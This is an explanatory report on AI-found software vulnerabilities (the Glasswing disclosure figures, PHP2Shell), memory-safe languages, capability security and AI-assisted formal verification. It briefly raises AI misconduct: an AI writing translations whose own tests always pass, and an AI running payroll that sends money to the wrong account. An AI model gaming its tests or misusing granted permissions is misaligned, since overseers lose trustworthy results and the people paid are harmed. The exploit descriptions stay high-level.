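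Anthropic's public dashboard for 2 November shows 5,087 flaws disclosed to 680 projects. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of them. In May, 1,596 flaws of every severity had been disclosed and 97 fixed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12% between the two counts, while the number without one tripled to about 4,500.

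The 90-day window no longer explains most of this. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by May, about 60% of the flaws disclosed by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some may have had patches that Anthropic missed, and maintainers may have decided that others were not worth fixing.

### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, counts only 217 fixes for the same date. The main figures in circulation measure different things:

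| Figure for November 2026 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything Claude models flagged, most of it still unreviewed |
| Disclosed | 5,087 | Reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review |
| Patched, according to Anthropic | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, announced or not |
| Fixed, according to VulnCheck | 217 | Entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger |
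| Credited, according to VulnCheck | 442 | Entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic |

Between early September and early November, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites the ledger's figure and calls the results damning. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. Anthropic could resolve the discrepancy by reconciling its two counts.

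VulnCheck's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Headline totals of "serious" flaws based on Claude's ratings are therefore probably much too high.

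In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier raised broader doubts in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He wrote this 17 days after the May figures, when few of the disclosure windows had closed. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, which the public can now check. It still withholds details of most flaws, which is hard to avoid while they have no patches.

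Curl's experience helps explain why maintainers complain even though Anthropic reports that 94% of reviewed findings are real. In early November, curl's maintainers received 45 vulnerability reports from a scanning service that Anthropic had opened to open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. About 91% of the reports identified a real fault, which is close to Anthropic's figure, but only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised.

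Each report also takes time to read. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are always too long and that most of the fixes still needed human work. Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so they could rest. He calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

### Attacks on known flaws

The CVE catalogue gained 93,450 entries between the start of 2026 and 9 November. VulnCheck traces about 0.5% of them to Anthropic, so Glasswing cannot account for much of the year's surge. Software companies are releasing more patches too. Microsoft expects its monthly total to keep growing for some time, according to The Hacker News (2026), and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number.

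VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may not have been much use to attackers, as VulnCheck believes, but we should also expect few attacks if Glasswing worked as planned and defenders found and repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them. The low number therefore doesn't establish VulnCheck's conclusion that the flaws' danger was exaggerated.

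Attackers can also exploit many older flaws. IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) reports that VulnCheck tracked exploit code for 10,480 vulnerabilities in 2025. An owner who is slow to install patches may be vulnerable to many of these, even if few new flaws are discovered.

### PHP2Shell and a rushed repair

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had to quickly repair two critical flaws. An attacker could use the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, to take control of some web servers without logging in. Researchers at the security company Calif had found them in August. They used an AI model, but a person decided where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that researchers at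 another company, Wiz, said the underlying faults were decades old and that showing how to exploit them had been close to the limit of what people could do unaided.

PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) says the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The foundation had planned a coordinated release, but details leaked and one company published its patch early. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before PHP released its fixes, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

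Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix immediately. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its advice on the problem.

Attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers within hours of the release. Amazon described the flaws as broadly exploited that day, but *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*, from the Czech site Root.cz, reported that the first confirmed successful attack came about five days after the release, on a researcher's decoy servers. Three weeks after the release, ITPro counted millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though more may still be discovered. Most of the confirmed ones came through firewalls whose owners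 had left the administration pages open to the internet.

The damage was small partly because the attack was hard to carry out on live servers. When the news broke, 73% of PHP installations were running versions without active support. PHP published fixes for some of these old versions, but only as source code that users had to build themselves. If the attack had been easy, releasing the official patch quickly would have protected only a minority of sites in the first days.

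The repair was also incomplete. In November, PHP's maintainers fixed 17 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. One bypassed the October fix, so everyone who had updated had to update again, according to Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu*. Nobody had reported attacks using the new flaws by then.

### Whether giving defenders access first buys useful time

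Glasswing is meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, a security college, called it a chance to "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities" before attackers arrived, in comments to IT Brew. Nick Reese of New York University objected that a collection of unrepaired flaws would be a very attractive target for hostile states. His concern becomes more serious as the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows.

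How long a head start lasts depends on how far ahead the model is. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, which suggests a real lead. Stenberg was less impressed after a Mythos scan of curl in spring. Sethi quotes him in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* as calling the hype "primarily marketing." But curl is unusually well audited, so a strong model has less room to stand out there.

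In the rediscovery tests, small, cheap models could reproduce many of a stronger system's findings, though mainly when someone had already narrowed the search. This suggests that part of the lead was short-lived. The PHP flaws are better evidence of how quickly it shrank. Tom's Hardware attributes their discovery to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so another company's model was helping to find very serious flaws about four months after Glasswing began.

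The four-month head start was long enough to help organisations such as Mozilla, which had engineers ready to fix the flaws the model found and could send updates directly to users. It helped volunteer projects much less, because money for model use could not pay for maintainers' time. A head start helps more if it comes with paid reviewers and programmers.

In August, Anthropic began scanning code for business customers with a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, without letting them use the model directly, and it promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October, it opened three levels of access for vetted security professionals. Sharing only the scan results makes it harder for customers to misuse the model, but it adds to the backlog of reported flaws awaiting repair.

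In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term. They reason that AI can reduce an attacker's work, such as finding flaws and deceiving people, to fewer and faster steps. AI cannot as easily speed up the work of defenders, who have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without disrupting services. The Academies think restricting access to the best models may give defenders more time, but not much, because similar models will spread.

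The National Academies are more hopeful about the longer term. Defenders can see inside their own networks and could have AI check and repair them continuously, an advantage that attackers would struggle to copy. The National Academies say this depends on sustained investment and coordination, and warn that there is no accepted way to measure how good AI is at attack or defence. The gap between finding and fixing flaws in Glasswing supports their reasoning about the near term. However, PHP2Shell shows that even when conditions favour attackers, a serious flaw they learn about does not always lead to disaster.

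### Whether software is running out of flaws

When a program is close to saturation, a better searcher finds few flaws that earlier searches missed. In spring 2026, switching to a stronger model multiplied the number of flaws found in Firefox by more than ten, so Firefox was not close to saturation. PHP was also not close in November, when its maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws a month after the whole industry had been studying its code.

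Curl is a better candidate because it has about 185,000 lines of code and has been scrutinized for nearly 30 years. Even so, by November 2026 its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, about a third of all those the project has recorded. Most of the recent reports concern minor problems, which may mean that the serious ones are running out. But the Mythos scan in spring produced only one confirmed vulnerability, and a few months later someone reported the serious flaw that made Stenberg bring the October release forward. Unless that flaw entered the code after the scan, Mythos missed it, so a scan that finds little is weak evidence that few flaws remain.

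The number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November, over a fifth of the ledger. VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, although some duplicates may be repeats among Anthropic's own findings. If VulnCheck is right, the overlap between searchers is now far higher than the rediscovery rates RAND measured, which is good news for defenders who patch quickly.

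None of this shows that any large program is near saturation. Better evidence would be several new models in a row finding no serious flaws in the same program, even as programmers keep changing its code. For most open-source projects, repairs would have to speed up first. From May to November, Anthropic's models flagged about 15,000 more possible flaws, while the number with known patches grew by 532.

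## Safe languages and isolated components

Many of the worst software flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. These errors account for up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities, according to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). Memory safety is the absence of such errors, and some programming languages enforce it for almost all code. Using these languages would leave maintainers fewer flaws to repair, and isolating components from one another can limit the harm from the flaws that remain.

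### How a memory error gives an attacker control

Computer memory works like a long row of numbered boxes. Suppose a program written in the language C reserves boxes 1 to 8 for a visitor's name. Box 9 records whether the visitor is an administrator, with zero meaning no and anything else meaning yes. A visitor enters a nine-letter name. C does not check that the name fits, so the ninth letter lands in box 9 and the program treats the visitor as an administrator. This error is called a buffer overflow. In a real program, a nearby box may hold the location of the next instructions to run, and an attacker who can overwrite it may be able to take over the whole program.

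Another common error is use-after-free. One part of the program gives up a box in memory but keeps its number. Another part stores something new there, and the first part then reads or changes it by mistake.

Languages such as Python and C# prevent use-after-free with a garbage collector, which frees memory only when nothing refers to it. But the collector can cause delays that some software, such as the firmware in a phone's modem, cannot tolerate. Rust avoids these delays by checking the program before it runs, in the compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program. Each piece of data has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, either many at a time to read it or one at a time to change it. If a borrower might still use the data after its owner has gone, the compiler rejects the program.

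The length of a visitor's name isn't known when the program is compiled, so Rust checks it against the limit while the program runs. If the name has a ninth letter and there are only eight boxes, the program stops before writing that letter. An attacker may still be able to crash a service this way, but does not become an administrator.

### What unsafe code leaves open

Some code has to use raw memory addresses, for instance to control hardware. Rust allows this in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to make sure the addresses are valid. The marking shows reviewers where to look, but they can still miss mistakes.

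*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such mistake in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on a shared computer. Its programmers had used a memory-safe language, but an error in an unsafe operation let one customer's machine write into the host's memory. An attacker could easily have used the flaw to crash the host. Mythos Preview tried and failed to build an attack that took control of it.

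A mistake in an unsafe block can also affect safe code that relies on it. Bae (2026) reports in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that Microsoft's AI scanner found several such mistakes in Rust's standard library. Some allowed a program written entirely in safe Rust to cause a memory error. The library's programmers had assumed that other code would not stop halfway, that users' code was correct, or that the underlying system would behave as expected. The Rust compiler can also have bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic's tests found several dozen problems in it, including one that let safe code use freed memory.

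These discoveries do not mean that Rust is as dangerous as C. In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) warns against comparing the numbers of reported flaws, because the two communities treat potential flaws differently. Rust programmers consider a library faulty if any safe program could cause a memory error through it, even if no existing program does. C programmers would usually blame the program that misused the library.

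### Google's Android record

Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell over the period, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common.

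Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and remove the old ones. If a flaw lasts λ years on average and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the fraction left after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, about 14% of them remain after five years. A company that stops adding unsafe code can therefore expect its old code to become safer even without a rewrite.

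This formula probably overstates how safe old code is. It predicts that only about one flaw in 49,000 would last 27 years, the age of the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. With the longer lifetimes from a study that Google cites, the prediction is about one in 740. Yet many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. Researchers calculate average lifetimes from flaws already found, so the averages leave out those that only a better searcher would find.

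As of 2025, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in an image library, and Google fixed it before release. Even unfixed, it would have been unexploitable, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard areas that crash a program if it writes past the end.

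Google did not assign code to languages at random, so factors other than the language could explain part of the difference. Android's Rust code is newer, so people have had many fewer years to find flaws in it than in the C and C++ code. It may also do different jobs, and its unsafe parts get extra scrutiny. The Rust rate is also based on a single flaw, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.1 per million lines, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

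None of these factors seems large enough to account for the whole gap. Even if Google had found only one in a hundred of the flaws in its Rust code, the true density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the density in C and C++. The mechanism is also clear, because the Rust compiler rejects many memory errors. The comparison is good evidence that Rust greatly reduces these errors, though it is weak evidence for any exact ratio.

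For a fairer comparison, Google looked at Rust and C++ changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of programmers. Programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Programmers still have to learn Rust, but writing safer code does not seem to have slowed them down at Google.

### Translating old C code with AI

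Old code can be worth replacing if attackers can easily reach it. In *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, Jacobs describes how Google replaced part of a phone modem's firmware, which was too large and secret to rewrite in full. Google chose the part that reads replies from DNS, the internet's address directory, because it handles untrusted data. The Rust version added about 371 kilobytes.

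DARPA's more ambitious TRACTOR programme ("Translating All C to Rust") aims to translate old C code into Rust automatically, as well as a skilled Rust programmer would. The new program has to be memory-safe and behave like the old one. The compiler can check most of the memory safety, but checking that the two programs behave the same way is much harder.

*ENCRUST* (2026), a paper on a translation system, describes how several systems check whether a C program and its Rust translation are equivalent. One feeds the same generated inputs to both and compares the results. Another mechanically converts the C program into Rust that is faithful but hard to read, then uses it as a reference for the AI's more readable version. Others monitor the C program as it runs or test the finished translation as a whole. Tests like these can reveal differences, but they cannot rule out differences on untested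 inputs.

Intel's system for TRACTOR, IDEAS, translates one function or data structure at a time, starting with those the others depend on. The compiler rejects any translation containing unsafe code, and the AI tries again. IDEAS then adds a wrapper so the remaining C code can call the new Rust code and runs the mixed program against the available tests. If a test fails, the AI translates that piece again from scratch.

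Arvinte and Cornelius tried IDEAS on 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, chosen because they use memory in ways that are hard to translate. The table shows how many translations passed all their tests.

| Model | Without test results during translation | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

Some projects had only one test, so passing them all does not always mean much.

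The Intel researchers also translated a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files. This time they deliberately gave the AI no tests. Translating the roughly 112,000 lines of C code cost about $2,500, or 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 pieces. The result compiled without any unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. One cause was a line that checked whether two items were stored at the same address when it should have compared their contents. The AI had also left some file operations as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted.

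Repairs took eight hours of a person's time and about $6.50 of further AI use. After that, the program's benchmark ran without crashing, and one command gave exactly the right output on a large project. That is little time and money for so much code, but these two checks leave much of the program's behaviour untested.

AI can write the missing tests as well. Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 small C libraries at an average cost of about $13 per library. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches, the points where a program can take one path or another. IDEAS did as well with these tests as with tests written by experts. But the largest library had only about 3,500 lines. Also, an AI that writes both a translation and its tests may produce tests that always pass.

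The remaining differences could matter for security. The faulty comparison in the libgit2 translation was always false. If a similar mistake made a login check always pass, anyone could log in, and the code would still be memory-safe. Translation can therefore replace a memory error with a logic error that nobody has looked for yet.

### Programs that can use only what they have been handed

The principle of least privilege is to give each program, or part of a program, only the access it needs for its job. Most desktop programs get far more. A document viewer normally runs with all its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes control of it with a malicious document can read the user's other files and send them over the internet.

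Capability-based security prevents this by requiring a program to hold a capability for each thing it uses. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies something, such as a file, and lets its holder use it in certain ways. When the user wants to read a document, a trusted part of the operating system shows the list of files. The user picks one, and the system gives the viewer a capability to read that file. The viewer has no capability for any other file or for the network. An attacker who takes control of the viewer can read the document and display false text, but cannot reach the user's photographs or send anything out.

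The same approach can contain untrustworthy parts inside a program. Modern programs include many libraries written by outside programmers, and each library usually gets all the access that the whole program has. Rust does not solve this problem. Caleb Stanford and co-authors at the University of California, Davis, show with counterexamples that Rust's guarantees do not generally extend to third-party code, even when all of it is safe Rust. A library that only resizes pictures can do much less harm if the program gives it only a picture.

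Peterson and colleagues traced capability-based security to a 1966 paper. Their most urgent recommendation by far was to use it to upgrade the software of the US electricity grid. They listed Capsicum and CHERI among the promising ways to add it to existing systems, but industry had not widely adopted either by 2017.

### Capsicum and CHERI

Capsicum adds capabilities to the FreeBSD operating system. A program starts normally, opens the files and connections it needs, and then enters "capability mode". From then on it cannot open anything by name, whether a file or an internet address, and can use only what it already holds or what another program passes to it. It can also limit each capability, for example to reading only. When researchers at Cambridge University and Google introduced Capsicum in 2010, they needed only about 100 lines of code to confine parts of the Chromium browser. Confining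 a program takes more work when its parts are tangled together, because programmers first have to separate them.

Capsicum's restrictions depend on the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, so one serious flaw there can remove them all. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built an attack on FreeBSD's file-sharing server that gave full control of the machine to someone who had not logged in. A far smaller kernel, such as the formally verified seL4, offers a stronger foundation.

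CHERI, developed by Cambridge University and the research institute SRI International, puts capabilities into the processor. An ordinary pointer is a number that gives a place in memory. A CHERI pointer also carries limits on which area of memory a program can reach with it and what the program can do there. A hidden tag marks the pointer as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data. Programs can narrow a pointer's limits but never widen them. In the example of the nine-letter name, the pointer would cover only boxes 1 to 8, so the processor would stop the program before it changed box 9. Programmers can also use these pointers to isolate parts of a program from each other.

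CHERI's main attraction is that it protects C code without translating it into another language. In 2021, researchers adapted about six million lines of desktop software to it by changing roughly one line in 4,000. However, CHERI requires new processors, and its pointers take up twice as much memory as ordinary 64-bit ones. The limits on a pointer do not stop use-after-free, so additional software is needed to cancel old pointers. Microsoft's security engineers estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. That estimate covers only past flaws, and attackers facing CHERI would look for different ones. CHERI's memory checks also do not prevent leaks through processor side channels, such as the time an operation takes.

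### Logic errors and misused permissions

A program can stay within its own memory and still do the wrong thing. Kobzol gives the example of an administration page whose programmer forgot to check that the visitor is an administrator, a mistake programmers can make in any language.

AI is getting better at finding such errors. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic's models looked for 21 known logic errors in four open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some newer models remembered many of the older errors from training, but results also improved on the nine errors that no model recognised. Sonnet found none of those, Opus found one and Mythos found five. Anthropic's tests also uncovered a logic error in Caliptra that could have allowed a chip to run unapproved firmware, which Caliptra is supposed to prevent.

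Capabilities can limit the damage from a logic error, but only if people grant them carefully. Users who tire of access requests may give the document viewer their whole home folder, and an attacker who takes control of the viewer can then read everything there. Even well-chosen permissions can be misused. A payroll program has to be able to pay people, so an attacker who controls it, or an AI that a company has put in charge of it, can send money to the wrong account without breaking any memory rule or exceeding any permission. Spending limits and a second person's approval protect better against this.

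## Mathematical proof that software is secure

A memory-safe language rules out one class of errors in any program, while formal verification can rule out any behaviour that someone can describe exactly, such as a login page letting in the wrong person. Unlike a search for flaws, a correct proof covers every possible input.

### A proof for a four-step program

Suppose a program adds up the numbers in a list. The list has n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and the program works like this:

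1. Set i to 0 and the total to 0.
2. If i is less than n, go to step 3. Otherwise stop.
3. Add entry i to the total.
4. Add 1 to i and go back to step 2.

Verification starts with a specification. The specification here is that the program never reads outside the list, so 0 ≤ i < n must hold whenever it reaches step 3. Verification then needs a model, which is a mathematical description of what each step does. In this model, i is a whole number, and step 4 replaces i with i + 1.

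The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point. The invariant here is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n at step 2. It is true at the start, because i is 0 and a list cannot have fewer than 0 entries. The program goes on to step 3 only if i < n, so at that point 0 ≤ i < n, as the specification requires. Since i and n are whole numbers and i < n, i + 1 is at most n, so the invariant is still true when the program returns to step 2. The proof covers lists of every length, while a tester could try only some.

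Finally, a checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of logical rules. If the programmer had written "at most n" instead of "less than n" in step 2, the program would read one entry past the end of the list. No valid proof would then exist, so the checker would reject every attempt.

The example also shows two ways a valid proof can mislead. The specification does not mention the total, so a program that added every entry twice would pass. The model may also differ from the machine. The proof was about ordinary whole numbers, where adding 1 always gives a larger number. Suppose the real program stores i in eight bits, which can hold only whole numbers from −128 to 127. If the list has 300 entries, i will reach 127, and on most computers adding 1 then gives −128, so the program reads memory outside the list.

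Proof tools differ in how much code people have to trust. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every step. With verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes invariants and an automatic solver handles the remaining steps. This saves work, but the solver is a large program that could have bugs.

### seL4, a verified operating system kernel

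The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that needs full control of the processor, while drivers and file systems run outside it like ordinary programs. seL4 uses capabilities to control what each program can access.

In 2009, the kernel's developers proved that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes, which rules out crashes and buffer overflows in that code. They later proved that, under this specification, a program cannot change data (integrity) or read it (confidentiality) without permission. They also showed that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users of supported processors no longer have to trust the compiler.

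According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, and the whole project took about 25 person-years. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put the later total at 480,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code. By their account, designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took another nine. The verified kernel was about 10% slower than an unverified competitor at passing messages between programs, the most important measure of a microkernel's speed.

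The developers list what they take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | People have reviewed these lines (about 340 on ARM processors) but not verified them |
| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines run before the kernel reaches the state where the proof begins |
| The hardware works as modelled | Someone tampers with a chip, or a cosmic ray changes the memory |
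| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The proof leaves out the details of these operations |
| The developers found every condition for the kernel's own use of memory | They drew up this list by hand and may have missed one |
| Devices that write directly to memory behave properly | A faulty driver for such a device could let it overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every channel that can leak secrets (confidentiality only) | The developers know this is false, because timing leaks are outside the model |

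They also assume that the logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but they consider the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause trouble. A very capable attacker would therefore probably look for weaknesses in the table's assumptions. The attacker could also target the programs running on seL4, because the kernel isolates them from each other but does not make them correct.

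### The HACMS tests

DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether verified software could withstand skilled attackers. It hired a "red team", led by the engineering laboratory Draper, and gave it six weeks with each vehicle, along with the documents and source code. The rules excluded attacks that required touching the vehicle, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

The red team easily defeated the original quadcopter. While it was flying, they connected to it, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

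Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in languages designed for verification. They proved that it was memory-safe, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in.

The next test started with an attacker already inside. Researchers put the camera software on an ordinary Linux system and used seL4 to separate it from the software that communicated with the ground. They did the same on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. This time the red team received full administrator rights on the Linux side. Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the red team had neither escaped from the Linux system nor disrupted either vehicle's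 operation. In one test, the red team attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

DARPA later publicised the result with a video in which hackers got into an ordinary quadcopter through its camera, replaced its encryption keys and flew it to their own base. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the verified version "unhackable". The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), reports an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but says vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft had a geofence to keep it inside a set area, but the geofence's specification did not match what people wanted, and the red team found a violation. They could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Some users of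 the verification tools believed they had guarantees that the tools did not provide. Communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the programme, also had weaknesses.

HACMS is still the best practical evidence that verified isolation works, because experts with the source code and a foothold inside the system failed to get past the isolation in six weeks. The test is weaker evidence about attackers far more capable than people. Whether isolation would stop them depends on the proof and on whether its assumptions are true.

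### Faults that outsiders found in verified software

A compiler is a good test of verification because it has a clear job and testers can check its output automatically. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They found bugs in all 11 compilers and reported more than 325 in total.

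One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the unverified part of the front end, which first reads the program. Two more came from the model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. Yang and colleagues found no bugs that produced wrong code in the verified middle stages, despite using about six years of processor time. The other compilers had many bugs in their middle stages. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

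Csmith later found cases where a newer version of CompCert stopped with an internal error, according to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. These errors did not contradict the proof, which allows the compiler to fail but not to produce a wrong program.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at software that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. They examined three verified research prototypes and found 16 bugs:

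- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. One let a client hide extra commands inside an ordinary request.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications. One specification failed to require that the system carry out each request exactly once.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study, searching specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, and found none. Similar unverified systems, even mature ones, have many such bugs.

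In both studies, the proofs held and the faults were in the parts around the verified code. This helps defenders, because the specifications, shims and tools that contained all 16 bugs typically had only a few hundred lines each. Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing kit that could detect 13 of the bugs. But an attacker can concentrate on the same parts, so they still need ordinary security testing.

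### How far AI has cut the cost

seL4's proof took 11 person-years for 10,000 lines of code, or about two hours of expert work per line. Few organisations could justify that. AI has greatly reduced the work required, but how much depends on what people want to prove.

DafnyBench is a benchmark that removes the hints and invariants from verified programs and asks a model to restore them. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for a single model, and 96% of the problems were solved by at least one model. Starting from a description in English is harder. *VeriContest* (May 2026) tested ten models on programming-contest problems. The best scores were 98% for writing code, 57% for writing a specification and 14% for proving that given code met a given specification.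 The best score for all three together was 7%. These scores may be out of date, because *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) presented a new system for the same benchmark.

Agents that can run a checker and try again have done much more than you would expect from the May scores. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system from MIT with 6,657 lines of code. It took 102 days, including the time to invent the method. If they both worked on it full time, that is about ten minutes per line. The agents wrote 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for each line of code, compared with 48 for seL4. The extra length adds little work for people, since nobody has to read the proof.

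One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers every way in which up to eight processor cores can interleave their work, as well as power cuts at any moment. A bug almost anywhere in the kernel could make it false. During the work, they found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard model of the processor.

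The comparison with seL4 is inexact because the xv6 proof goes deeper into the hardware and handles more simultaneous activity, but does not show that programs will keep making progress or that one program cannot leak data to another. The two researchers are experts who planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar saving for security software. At the German company secunet, AI agents wrote and verified most of a software collection of about 78,000 lines, including encryption and secure networking. For one encryption scheme, a person spent about six hours supervising the agents, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving from this single comparison. For most of the collection, the proofs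 show only that the code avoids errors such as reading outside an array, not that it computes the right answer.

The largest effort so far is by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, averaging about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. The proofs cover the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

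These projects undermine the 2017 advice of Fisher and colleagues, who recommended that people write new code together with its proof because verifying existing code was too hard. xv6 and the 123 libraries already existed, and nobody had written xv6 with verification in mind. If the cost keeps falling, people could verify much of the C code that they cannot afford to replace. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes several companies that hope to verify the world's software with AI, but notes that someone must first specify how each application should behave. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says that AI has changed the cost of producing proofs but not, by itself, "the cost of trusting them".

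### Using proofs from an untrusted AI

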